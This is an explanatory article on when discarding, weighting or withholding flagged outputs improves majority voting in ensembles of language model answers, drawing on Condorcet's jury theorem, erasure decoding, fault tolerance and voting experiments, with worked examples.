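# When abstention and uncertainty flags improve the reliability of ensembles and multi-model AI pipelines

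## What it means to flag, discard or withhold an AI output

A language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a question, usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Many systems use this variation by collecting several outputs for one question, from one or more models, and combining them into a single answer. Together, these outputs form an *ensemble*. Some outputs show signs of trouble, such as low confidence or garbled formatting. A *flag* marks an output as untrustworthy, and a system can respond to it in several ways that lead to different answers.

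Suppose a pipeline returns five outputs for 387 × 46. Two give the correct answer, 17,802, and three give 17,702 because of a lost carry. A length check has flagged one of the three wrong outputs because it is much longer than the rest.

Under *plain voting*, every output counts equally and the most common answer wins, which here is 17,702 by three to two. *Discarding* removes flagged outputs before the vote, which leaves two against two, and the system needs some way to break the tie. If it requests a sixth output and gets 17,802, the right answer wins. *Weighting* keeps all five outputs but gives more weight to the more trusted ones. If the flag halves a vote, 17,702 still wins, by 2.5 to 2. A finer score can change the result. If the right outputs score 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, 17,802 wins by 1.7 to 1.3. *Withholding* means giving no final answer, or passing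 the question on to a stronger model or a person. A system that requires four votes out of five would withhold here, because the most common answer has only three.

Discarding a flagged output can also make the result worse. If the vote had been three to two for the correct answer, 17,802, and one of the three correct outputs had been flagged, discarding it would have turned a correct result into a tie. *Abstention* covers both discarding, where a member of the ensemble abstains, and withholding, where the whole system does, and the two have quite different effects.

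### Why voting helps at all

The simplest ensemble comes from *repeated sampling*, asking one model the same question several times with some randomness. Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced *self-consistency*, which takes the most common answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small open model Qwen3-8B is right 68% of the time with one output and 82% with a vote over 512. The extra outputs used 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

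The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Take an odd number $n$ of voters who choose between two options. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where each term is the probability of exactly $k$ correct votes. For five voters at $p = 0.8$, the cases of three, four and five correct votes contribute 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which sum to 0.942. In *odds*, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, the vote moves the system from 4 to about 16.

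Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove that the probability rises with $n$ by adding two voters at a time. The newcomers matter only when the existing vote is one apart. Two right newcomers rescue a majority that was wrong by one vote, and two wrong newcomers sink a majority that was right by one. With $n = 2m+1$, the net effect is

$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

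At $p = 0.8$, this raises the system's accuracy from 0.8 with one voter to 0.896 with three, 0.942 with five and 0.967 with seven, and accuracy approaches 1 as more voters are added. When $p$ is below one half, the last factor is negative and each added pair lowers accuracy. For example, five voters at $p = 0.4$ reach a correct majority only 32% of the time.

The theorem needs voters who are better than chance and make independent errors. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that the original version also requires that voters be equally competent, that there be exactly two options, and that everyone pick one of them. Discarding outputs breaks the last condition because some voters no longer vote.

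As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters who never communicate can still err together because they share evidence, concepts or methods. *Shared error* here means that several outputs give the same wrong answer more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

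Repeated sampling has a version of this problem because $p$ changes from question to question, even though separate random draws from one model are independent for a fixed question. A model that is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest has an average accuracy of 0.8, and voting over any number of samples leaves it at 0.8. Qwen3-8B's result on AIME fits this pattern. A majority of 512 independent votes, each with a 0.68 chance of being right, would almost never be wrong, yet the vote failed on 18% of the problems.

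The theorem also gives a baseline for flags. Shteingart and colleagues show that when voters are equally accurate and independent, and both options are equally likely beforehand, no way of counting the votes beats a plain majority. A flag can therefore improve on plain voting only if it carries information about which outputs are better. Dropping votes at random would lower accuracy. If one of five voters who are each 0.8 accurate is dropped, and a coin toss settles ties, the remaining four reach an accuracy of 0.896, the same as with three.

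Voting matters even more in a *pipeline*, where the output of one model, or of one call to a model, is the input of the next. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, using 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. Each step produced one move and the resulting position, from which the next step started, so a single mistake would spoil everything after it. A chain whose steps are each right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. If Condorcet's assumptions held, a majority vote of five at each step would cut the error rate per step from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000, and the same chain would succeed 99.9% of the time.

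In other pipelines, when a model withholds an answer, the question moves to a fallback. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a base model that passes questions to a larger model, which passes them to a human expert.

### Where flags come from

The most direct source is the model's stated confidence. A developer can ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, or show it the answer again and ask whether the answer is true. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests the second method and finds that results vary by model and test.

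Token probabilities give a flag without any extra question. At each position the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and Fu and colleagues turn these into a score for position $i$:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

The sum runs over the $k$ most probable tokens. A high score means confidence, because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the other tokens in the sum have tiny probabilities and their negative logarithms are large. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a score of 2.3, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8. Fu and colleagues then average these scores over the whole output, over its least confident stretches, or over its last 2,048 tokens, and treat outputs with low averages as suspect.

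Length and format checks are cruder and need no access to probabilities. Meyerson and colleagues discarded every response that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and sampled a new one. Software could have repaired many of the format errors, but they chose not to use it because they thought a model that gets the format wrong has probably reasoned incorrectly too.

Disagreement among the outputs is a flag on the question as a whole. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much a narrow vote should lower trust. If fourteen independent voters are each correct with probability 0.7, the majority is correct with probability 0.938, but this falls to 0.845 once the vote is known to be 8 to 6. Some disagreement is normal even in a very good panel. With twenty voters who are each correct with probability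 0.9, the majority is almost certainly right, but at least two voters dissent about 61% of the time. Agreement can also mislead. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) deals with medical questions on which all the outputs agree because they share a misconception, so counting votes cannot reveal the error.

The remaining source of flags is a separate checker. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model's disagreement with the first as the flag. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the model's answer is correct.

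Most of these methods produce a score and flag the output when that score crosses a threshold. *AUROC* measures how well a confidence score separates correct outputs from wrong ones, without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random correct output ranks above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Four things "reliability" can mean

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer is much older than language models; *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's work of 1970. In this field, *coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct. If a system receives $N$ questions and answers $C$ correctly and $E$ incorrectly, its coverage is $(C+E)/N$, its selective accuracy is $C/(C+E)$, and its accuracy over all questions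 is $C/N$.

Zhang and colleagues compare a cautious system that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with a bolder one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. On 10,000 questions the figures are:

| Measure | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Selective accuracy | 99% | 90% |
| Correct answers | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |

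When two systems face the same questions, accuracy over all questions and the number of correct answers always rank them the same way. The other two measures favour the cautious system, but one of them, the number of wrong answers, can be reduced by withholding answers at random, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The table also does not show which system is better at judging its own answers. The bolder system might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, so a fair comparison needs equal coverage.

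To give a system a single score, an evaluator has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets the penalty with a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and a withheld one scores zero. At $\tau = 0.5$, the bolder system averages 0.32 per question and the cautious one 0.02. At $\tau = 0.95$, the bolder system falls to −0.04, while the cautious one stays just above zero. A claim that a method "improves reliability" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure and, often, the penalty for wrong answers.

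Withholding outputs without a fallback can never raise the number of correct answers, however good the flags are. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for systems that answer only when enough outputs agree. Requiring more votes removes some answers without replacing them, so the number of correct answers can only stay the same or fall. Selective accuracy can still rise considerably, as in the paper's multiplication test, where it went from 0.61 under the most permissive voting to 0.88 under strict voting. With a fallback, the number of correct answers can rise too, but the stronger model or the person supplies the extra ones.

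Discarding outputs can raise the number of correct answers without outside help, because it can change which answer wins the vote. Fu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-8B on 30 problems from the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition. A plain vote over 512 outputs per problem was right 69.6% of the time. Keeping only the tenth of outputs with the most confident endings, and weighting their votes by confidence, raised this to 83.9%, a gain of about four problems. The same method lowered the larger model GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%, a loss of about one problem. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) later compared filters of this type using 128 outputs per question, and found that they mostly changed the plain vote's results only marginally.

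### Where the positions part

Those who favour discarding flagged outputs argue that these are wrong so often that the vote is more accurate without them. Those who favour weighting reply that even a doubtful output carries some information, so the system should keep it but give its vote less weight. Those who favour withholding argue that when the outputs disagree, the winning answer may be too unsafe to give however the votes are counted, so the system should pass the question on or give no answer.

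Which of them is right in a given system depends on four questions. How much more often do the flags mark wrong outputs than right ones? Do the outputs contain the same mistakes? What replaces a discarded output, and what are the drawbacks of replacing it? And do the flags still work when an attacker tries to defeat them, or when the inputs differ from those the designers used to tune them?

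## The case for discarding flagged outputs before the vote

An undetected wrong output harms a vote more than a missing one does, because it cancels a correct output rather than just reducing the evidence. If discarding flagged outputs removes wrong ones, the vote should become more accurate even though it counts fewer outputs.

Discarding wrong outputs before the vote can make an ensemble much more reliable. If five independent outputs each have a 20% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If every wrong output is flagged and discarded, the system fails only when all five are wrong, which happens 0.03% of the time, or about 180 times less often. Real flags miss some wrong outputs and mark some right ones, so no actual system achieves the full gain, and the case for discarding flagged outputs depends on how much of it remains.

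### Erasures and errors

Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, describes this tradeoff exactly. A sender protects a message by using only certain strings of symbols, called *codewords*, that differ from one another in many positions. The *minimum distance* $d$ of a code is the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. When a message is damaged in transit, a position is an *erasure* if the receiver knows its symbol was lost, and an *error* if it holds a wrong symbol that nothing marks as wrong.

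A code can always repair $d-1$ erasures. Any two codewords still differ in at least one surviving position, so only one codeword fits what arrived. Errors are harder, because the receiver has to choose the codeword closest to the received string without knowing which symbols to distrust. If $e$ symbols have changed, the true codeword is $e$ positions away and a false one may be as near as $d-e$. The true one is certain to be closest only if $e < d-e$, so the code is sure to repair errors only up to the whole part of $(d-1)/2$. For a mixture, *Algorithmizing the Multiplicity Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2021) gives the condition under which a standard decoder succeeds:

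$$2 \times \text{errors} + \text{erasures} < d$$

The five-fold repetition code sends a single bit as 00000 or 11111, so $d = 5$. It can correct four erasures, because one correct symbol is enough to recover the bit, but only two errors, because a third would make the majority wrong. It can also correct one error together with two erasures, which leave two correct symbols and one wrong one. With one error and three erasures, one correct symbol and one wrong one remain, so the vote is tied.

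Plain voting over five outputs to a yes-or-no question follows the condition above. A wrong output left in the vote counts as two toward the limit, a discarded output counts as one, and a right output left in counts as zero. Discarding a wrong output therefore lowers the total by one, and discarding a right output raises it by one. If seven of ten flagged outputs are wrong, keeping all ten adds fourteen to the total and discarding them adds ten. If only three are wrong, keeping them adds six, and discarding them still adds ten. By this count, discarding is better when more than half of the flagged outputs are wrong.

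A receiver often has a finer measure of reliability than a yes-or-no flag, such as the signal strength at each position. But the fast decoders for many codes accept only a symbol or a blank, not "probably a 1". According to *On Decoding of Generalized Concatenated Codes and Matrix-Product Codes* (2020), Forney addressed this problem in 1965 by sorting the symbols into several classes of reliability, a method he called generalized minimum distance decoding. The method runs an ordinary decoder several times, each time erasing a different number of the least reliable symbols (*Adaptive Single-Trial Error/Erasure Decoding for Binary Codes*, 2010). Forney proved that on a good channel, with about $d/2$ runs, its error rate approaches that of maximum likelihood decoding, which always picks the codeword most likely to have produced the received signal.

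Another way to choose the erasures is to erase every symbol whose reliability falls below a threshold. In *On Generalized Minimum Distance Decoding Thresholds for the AWGN Channel*, Senger, Sidorenko and Zyablov (2009) worked out which thresholds make decoding errors least likely on a channel with a standard kind of random noise. Similarly, an ensemble can discard every output whose confidence score falls below a threshold.

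The earlier multiplication example illustrates Forney's method. The two right outputs had scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the three wrong ones had 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With nothing erased, the wrong answer wins. Erasing the two least reliable outputs removes two wrong ones, and the right answer wins by two to one. Erasing four leaves only the right output with a score of 0.9. These three runs produce two candidates, and the decoder picks the one that agrees better with the received symbols, weighted by their reliability. As before, the right answer wins under this weighting.

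This last step is a weighted vote, which complicates Forney's support for discarding. With only two candidates, a weighted vote over all five outputs would have given the same result without any erasures. Erasures are valuable in long codes, where there are too many codewords to compare one by one and the decoder needs a quick way to find good candidates. The method is therefore a strong argument for discarding only when the combining step cannot use scores.

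### Faults that fall silent and faults that give wrong values

Designers of fault-tolerant computers use a similar count. To survive $f$ failed units, a system needs $f+1$ units if every failed unit stops producing output, because at least one working unit remains to give the right answer. If failed units can send wrong values to a voter that never fails, the system needs $2f+1$ units so that the working units still form a majority.

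The requirement rises to $3f+1$ units when there is no trusted voter and the units must agree by exchanging messages. A faulty unit can then send different values to different units, which engineers call a *Byzantine* fault. Three units cannot handle even one such fault. Suppose unit A sends "1" to unit B, and unit C reports to B that A sent it "0". B cannot tell whether A sent two different values or C misreported A's value. Unforgeable signatures on the messages would let B tell, because C could not alter A's value, but without them the system needs a fourth unit.

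With five units, a system can therefore survive four silent failures, two failures that give wrong values to a trusted voter, or one Byzantine failure. Most AI ensembles fit the second case, because an ordinary program collects and counts the outputs. A check that reliably removed failed outputs would turn wrong values into silent failures, raising the number of tolerable failures from two to four. Meyerson and colleagues used this idea in the length and format checks of their million-step pipeline.

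The comparison has limits. A check can recognize a badly formatted response with certainty, but a fluent wrong answer is much harder to detect, so a large share of failures may go unflagged and stay in the vote. The figure of $2f+1$ is also a worst case, in which all the wrong outputs agree. On a question with many possible answers, two right outputs out of five are enough to win if the three wrong ones all differ. Unnoticed errors therefore do as much harm as the count suggests only when the outputs share a mistake.

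### When a weaker pair makes the vote worse

Both of these counts concern guarantees against a fixed number of failures. The designer of an ensemble usually has an estimate of how often flagged and unflagged outputs are right instead. Keeping every output that is right more often than not can lower the accuracy of a majority vote, as Feld and Grofman (1984) showed in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*.

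Suppose an ensemble has an odd number $n = 2m+1$ of unflagged outputs, each right with probability $p$, and two flagged outputs, each right with probability $q$. There are two possible answers, and all errors are independent. As in the proof of Condorcet's theorem, adding the two flagged outputs to the vote changes the result only when the leading answer is ahead by one vote and both flagged outputs oppose it.

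The newcomers rescue the vote when exactly $m$ of the unflagged outputs are right and both newcomers are right as well. The probability of this is

$$\binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{m+1} q^2$$

They spoil the vote when exactly $m+1$ of the unflagged outputs are right and both newcomers are wrong:

$$\binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1} (1-p)^m (1-q)^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in accuracy:

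$$\Delta = \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^m \left[(1-p)\,q^2 - p\,(1-q)^2\right]$$

This is positive only when

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2 > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Adding the pair therefore helps only if the square of a flagged output's odds of being correct exceeds the odds for a single unflagged output. This condition does not depend on the size of the group. When the unflagged votes differ by one, all but one of them cancel out, so the pair must provide stronger evidence than one unflagged output.

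A majority vote among three independent outputs, each with accuracy 0.9, is correct 97.2% of the time. Adding two outputs with accuracy 0.6 lowers this to 94.3%, even though each is better than chance. The right answer leads two to one among the original three in 24.3% of cases, and both added outputs are wrong in 16% of those, which turns 3.9% of all votes from right to wrong. The wrong answer leads two to one in 2.7% of cases, and both added outputs are right in 36% of those, which corrects about 1% of all votes. The added pair can overturn a one-vote lead even though it provides weaker evidence than one original output, with combined odds of 2.25 (1.5 squared) against 9.

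A voter with accuracy 0.6 is right more often than wrong, so adding the pair raises the right answer's average lead from 2.4 votes to 2.8. But the pair also makes the result more variable, and with three strong voters, the added variability lowers the majority's accuracy more than the larger lead raises it.

The required accuracy rises with the quality of the unflagged outputs:

| Accuracy of each unflagged output | Accuracy above which a flagged pair helps |
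|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

*Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) extends the rule to groups whose members differ in accuracy. If everyone is better than chance, adding two members is sure to make the majority more accurate when the product of their odds of being right exceeds the odds of the best existing member. In the paper's example, voters with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.65 join a group whose members all have an accuracy of 0.7. They lower the group's average accuracy, but the majority becomes more accurate because the product of their odds is about 2.8, compared with odds of 2.3 for an existing member. Weak outputs can therefore be worth keeping when the others are not much better.

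Single outputs follow a different rule because one output can create or break a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, adding one output to an odd number of equally accurate outputs helps only if the new output is more accurate than the others. Adding one output with accuracy 0.6 to three with accuracy 0.9 lowers the vote's accuracy from 97.2% to 93.2%, and adding a second 0.6 output raises it to 94.3%. When members differ in accuracy, even a new member who is better than the group's average can lower the group's accuracy. In one of Feld and Grofman's examples, two members are always right and a third is right half the time, so the majority is always right. Adding a fourth member with accuracy 0.9 makes a tie possible and lowers the group's accuracy to 97.5%.

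In an even group, by contrast, adding any output that is more accurate than chance helps, because it breaks ties better than a coin flip. Suppose one of five outputs is flagged and the other four are each 90% accurate. Dropping the flagged output is the worst option, giving the vote an accuracy of 97.2%. Keeping it raises this to 97.7% if it is 60% accurate, and replacing it with a new output that is 90% accurate raises it to 99.1%.

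The pair rule also shows how accurate a flag has to be. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its flag marks 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. Of every 100 outputs, the flag marks 16 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so $q = 0.57$. It leaves 64 right ones and 8 wrong ones unmarked, so $p = 0.89$. The squared odds that a flagged output is right are 1.8, below the odds of 8 for an unflagged one, so the system should discard a flagged pair even though most flagged outputs are right. Coding theory's worst-case count would keep them. If the flag marks only 30% of the wrong outputs, $q$ rises to 0.73 and $p$ falls to 0.82. The squared odds for a flagged output are then 7.1, above the odds of 4.6 for an unflagged one, so the system should keep the pair.

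The same flag can also be useful on a weak model and harmful on a strong one. If the model is right 97% of the time and the flag again marks 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, about 92% of flagged outputs are right. The square of their odds of being right is about 116, which is higher than the odds of 65 for an unflagged output, so discarding them lowers accuracy. Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their confidence filter helped the weaker of two models and slightly hurt the stronger one.

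Assuming only two possible answers overstates the harm that flagged outputs can do on open-ended questions. There, two wrong flagged outputs can overturn a correct two-to-one majority only if both repeat the dissenter's mistake. If no two wrong outputs ever matched, keeping the pair would be safe however inaccurate flagged outputs were, because they could never defeat a correct majority. The rule therefore applies to yes-or-no questions and to open-ended questions on which most wrong outputs give the same answer. The case for discarding is weaker on other questions.

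### Why poorly informed voters abstain

The economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer reached a similar conclusion about elections in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996). They modeled two-candidate elections in which the better choice depends on a fact that some voters do not know. They found that less informed voters who are indifferent between the candidates strictly prefer to abstain, even when voting takes no time, effort or money. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) describes their model as one in which voters know either everything or nothing about the relevant fact, and some partisans vote for their own side whatever the fact is.

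A voter's ballot matters only when the others are tied or one vote apart. If some of the others are informed, a lead of one probably comes from someone who knows the answer, and an uninformed ballot either adds to that lead needlessly or cancels it. An uninformed voter has accuracy 0.5 and odds of 1, so a pair of such voters can never pass the break-even test derived above against anyone better than chance.

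The 1996 paper contained an error, which Fey and Kim (2000) addressed in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) proved versions of the result for small groups and tested them on 56 Princeton students.

The students voted in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each jar held six white balls, plus two red ones in jar 1 and two yellow ones in jar 2. Each student privately drew one ball, then voted for a jar or abstained. A coloured ball revealed the jar and a white ball carried no information, so each student had a one-in-four chance of knowing the answer. Everyone in the group received 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted. Ties were broken at random. Each student played 30 rounds.

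If all the uninformed students in this game abstain, the group is right 93% of the time, because it can fail only when nobody has drawn a coloured ball, and even then it has an even chance of being right. If they all guess, each vote has a 62.5% chance of being right, and the majority is right only 76% of the time.

In some rounds a computer added two or four votes for jar 1, whatever the truth, to play the part of partisans. The theory predicts that uninformed students should then sometimes vote for jar 2, since such a vote cancels a computer vote and leaves the decision to the informed students. When both jars were equally likely, the uninformed students did the following:

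| Computer votes for jar 1 | Predicted votes for jar 2 | Actual votes for jar 2 | Actual abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| 4 | 76% | 77% | 19% |

The informed students always voted for the jar they had identified. The uninformed ones followed the theory less closely when jar 1 had a 5/9 chance of being correct. With no computer votes, they should still have abstained, but they abstained 73% of the time and voted for jar 1 about 20% of the time.

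The few uninformed votes measurably reduced accuracy. With no computer votes and exactly one informed student, the group should always have been right, but it was right 87.5% of the time when the jars were equally likely and 75% of the time when jar 1 was more likely. A later paper, *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), reports very similar results for groups three times as large, with slightly more votes that the theory rules out.

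The rounds with computer votes are also relevant to AI ensembles. If some members are known to favour one answer regardless of the question, an uninformed member may do best to vote the other way. Abstaining is best only when the remaining votes are not biased in this way.

*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) replaced the split between informed and ignorant voters with a continuous range of expertise. In this model, poorly informed voters still abstain, but moderately informed voters keep voting even as the number of highly informed voters grows large, and turnout stays at around 50% to 60% in simple examples. An ensemble that discarded all but its few most trusted outputs would go further than this theory supports.

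### Agents that learn when to vote

The students in the laboratory knew whether they had drawn a coloured ball, but an AI system has to estimate how much its members know. It can estimate this from their record on earlier tasks. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, built a mathematical model of a group that does this.

The model has $N$ agents and $T$ rounds, with a new two-option task in each round. Agent $i$ is right with the same probability $p_i$ in every round, but it does not know $p_i$. In the first $T-1$ rounds, each agent answers privately, learns whether it was right, and updates its estimate of $p_i$. In the last round, each agent calculates the probability that its accuracy exceeds a critical level, usually 0.5, and votes only if that probability is above a threshold.

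Karge represents an agent's estimate of its own accuracy with a Beta distribution, a curve over possible accuracies from 0 to 1 that narrows as evidence comes in. If an agent starts with no evidence about its accuracy and then gets three tasks right and two wrong, the estimated probability that it is better than chance is about 0.65. The agent therefore votes if the threshold is 0.5 but abstains if it is 0.75.

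The main theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the final majority is right. If $v_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ votes in the last round, the expected lead of the right answer is

$$L = \sum_i v_i\,(2p_i-1)$$

An agent with $p_i$ above one half adds to the lead, an agent below one half takes away from it, and both count only as often as they vote. The bound is then

$$P(\text{majority right}) \ \ge\ 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{L^2}{8N + 2(T-1)\sum_i (2p_i-1)^2}\right)$$ The denominator limits how far chance can move the result away from that expectation. The bound applies only when the expected lead is positive, which the formula itself does not show because it squares the lead.

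The proof assumes that the agents' errors are independent of each other and from round to round. It also requires that each agent's accuracy stays fixed, that all tasks come from the same source, and that agents get truthful feedback after every practice task, including those on which they would have abstained. Karge proves that the probability of a correct majority then approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that average accuracy also stays clearly above one half and competent agents keep some minimum chance of voting.

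These results do not prove that the group does better with the gate than without it. The theorem guarantees a minimum success rate for the gated group but does not limit how well the same agents could do if all of them voted. The result for large groups does not show an advantage for the gate either, because, as Karge notes, earlier work had already shown that a group in which everyone votes approaches certainty when its average accuracy is above one half.

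Karge simulated groups in which half the agents had an accuracy of 0.75 and the other half 0.35, with 20 rounds and a critical level of 0.5, and repeated each simulation 2,000 times. The gated groups were right more often than the same mixture without a gate, and more often than a uniform group in which every agent had an accuracy of 0.55. This held even when the good agents initially believed they were bad and the bad ones believed they were good. The advantage disappeared at very high thresholds, where even the good agents could seldom gather enough evidence to vote.

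The size of the effect depends on the settings. With a threshold of 0.5 and no initial opinion, an agent votes if it got at least 10 of the 19 practice tasks right. Good agents qualify 99% of the time and bad ones 9% of the time. For 50 agents, the final vote is then right about 99% of the time, compared with about 73% when everyone votes and ties count as failures. The theorem guarantees the gated group only about a 17% chance of a correct vote. This guarantee weakens if practice continues for long enough, because its denominator keeps growing with $T$ after the gate has stopped improving.

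The simulated gain comes from an easy case, since the bad agents were worse than chance and removing them would help under almost any theory of voting. The break-even example, in which members with accuracy 0.6 dilute a group with accuracy 0.9, is harder. A critical level of 0.5 would let the weaker members vote once they had enough practice. To exclude them, a designer would have to raise the level to about 0.75, which Karge's model allows, and would need to know how good the other members are.

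Karge's gate also screens agents by their track record rather than by the particular answer, so it removes a weak agent's right answers along with its wrong ones and lets through every mistake of an agent that passes. This suits an ensemble of different models that have past questions with known answers to be scored on, although Karge leaves tests on language models to future work. It does not help with repeated sampling, where all the outputs come from one model with one track record, because the gate would admit all of them or none. A flag can help there only if it distinguishes between outputs on the same question.

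## The case for keeping every output and weighting it

A system that discards flagged outputs gives every output a weight of either zero or one. An output that barely fails the check is ignored, while one that barely passes counts as much as the best in the ensemble. Those who favour weighting object that this wastes information. Flagged outputs that are right 75% of the time are still evidence, and a system can use them by giving them less weight.

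### The best weights when accuracies are known

Suppose several outputs answer a yes-or-no question. Output $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Let $A$ be the outputs that answer yes and $B$ those that answer no. If the true answer is yes, every output in $A$ is right and every output in $B$ is wrong. If it is no, the reverse holds. Dividing the probability of these votes in the first case by their probability in the second gives

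$$\frac{P(\text{votes}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{votes}\mid\text{no})} = \prod_{i\in A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\ \Big/\ \prod_{i\in B}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each output multiplies the odds of its own answer by its odds of being right. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so yes is the more probable answer exactly when the outputs in $A$ have the larger total weight, where the weight of each output is

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

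*Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls this the log-odds rule. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often, and Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). Every pattern of right and wrong outputs has a mirror image, in which the right outputs are wrong and the wrong ones are right. Both patterns can produce the same votes if the correct answer is yes in one case and no in the other, so a system that receives only the votes can be right in just one of the two cases. The log-odds rule always picks the more probable case.

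This proof covers rules that discard some outputs and count the rest, so when the accuracies are known, discarding can match log-odds weighting but never beat it.

The weight is zero only at an accuracy of 0.5. It is 0.41 at 0.6, 1.39 at 0.8 and 2.20 at 0.9. Below 0.5 it is negative, which amounts to reversing the vote, as *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out. In Karge's simulations, half the agents had an accuracy of 0.35 and the gate usually kept them from voting. If their accuracy had been known, reversing their votes would have made each as useful as an agent with an accuracy of 0.65.

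Discarding flagged outputs can lower accuracy even when the flag correctly identifies the less reliable ones. Suppose three unflagged outputs are each right 80% of the time and two flagged ones 75% of the time. A majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of all five 92.6%. Adding the flagged pair changes the majority from wrong to right in 5.4% of cases and from right to wrong in 2.4%. The log-odds weights are 1.39 for each unflagged output and 1.10 for each flagged one, so any three outputs outweigh the other two, and the best rule is an unweighted vote over all five.

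In the earlier example of three outputs at 0.9 and two at 0.6, the same formula leads to the opposite conclusion. The weak pair has a combined weight of 0.81, less than the 2.20 of a single strong output, so it can never change the result, and weighting does exactly as well as discarding the pair. The break-even rule for flagged pairs is this same comparison of weights, written in odds. A designer who uses log-odds weights does not have to decide whether to keep or discard weak outputs, because the weights determine in each case whether those outputs can affect the result.

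Weighting can also beat both a plain vote and dropping the weak voters. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* gives an example with two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Each strong voter has a weight of 1/3 and each weak one 1/9, so the weak voters decide the outcome only when the strong ones disagree. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a plain vote and 90% if the weak voters are dropped and a coin toss settles disagreements. The weights do not have to be exact, since the log-odds formula makes a strong vote worth 5.4 weak ones rather than three, but the same side wins every time.

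How much a system loses by discarding depends on how good the discarded outputs are. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the optimal rule errs with probability at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

No term in this sum can be negative, since both factors change sign at 0.5. An output at 0.9 adds 0.88, one at 0.8 adds 0.42, one at 0.75 adds 0.27, and one at 0.6 adds 0.04. By this measure, 22 outputs at 0.6 add about as much as one at 0.9, so discarding a few of them makes little difference. Discarding an output at 0.75 is a substantial loss, because it adds two-thirds as much as one at 0.8.

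The weights also determine how much a flag should reduce a vote. For a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and the earlier flag, which marked 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, a flagged output should get about one-seventh the weight of an unflagged one. If the flag catches only 30% of the wrong outputs and still marks 20% of the right ones, the fraction rises to about two-thirds.

### More than two possible answers

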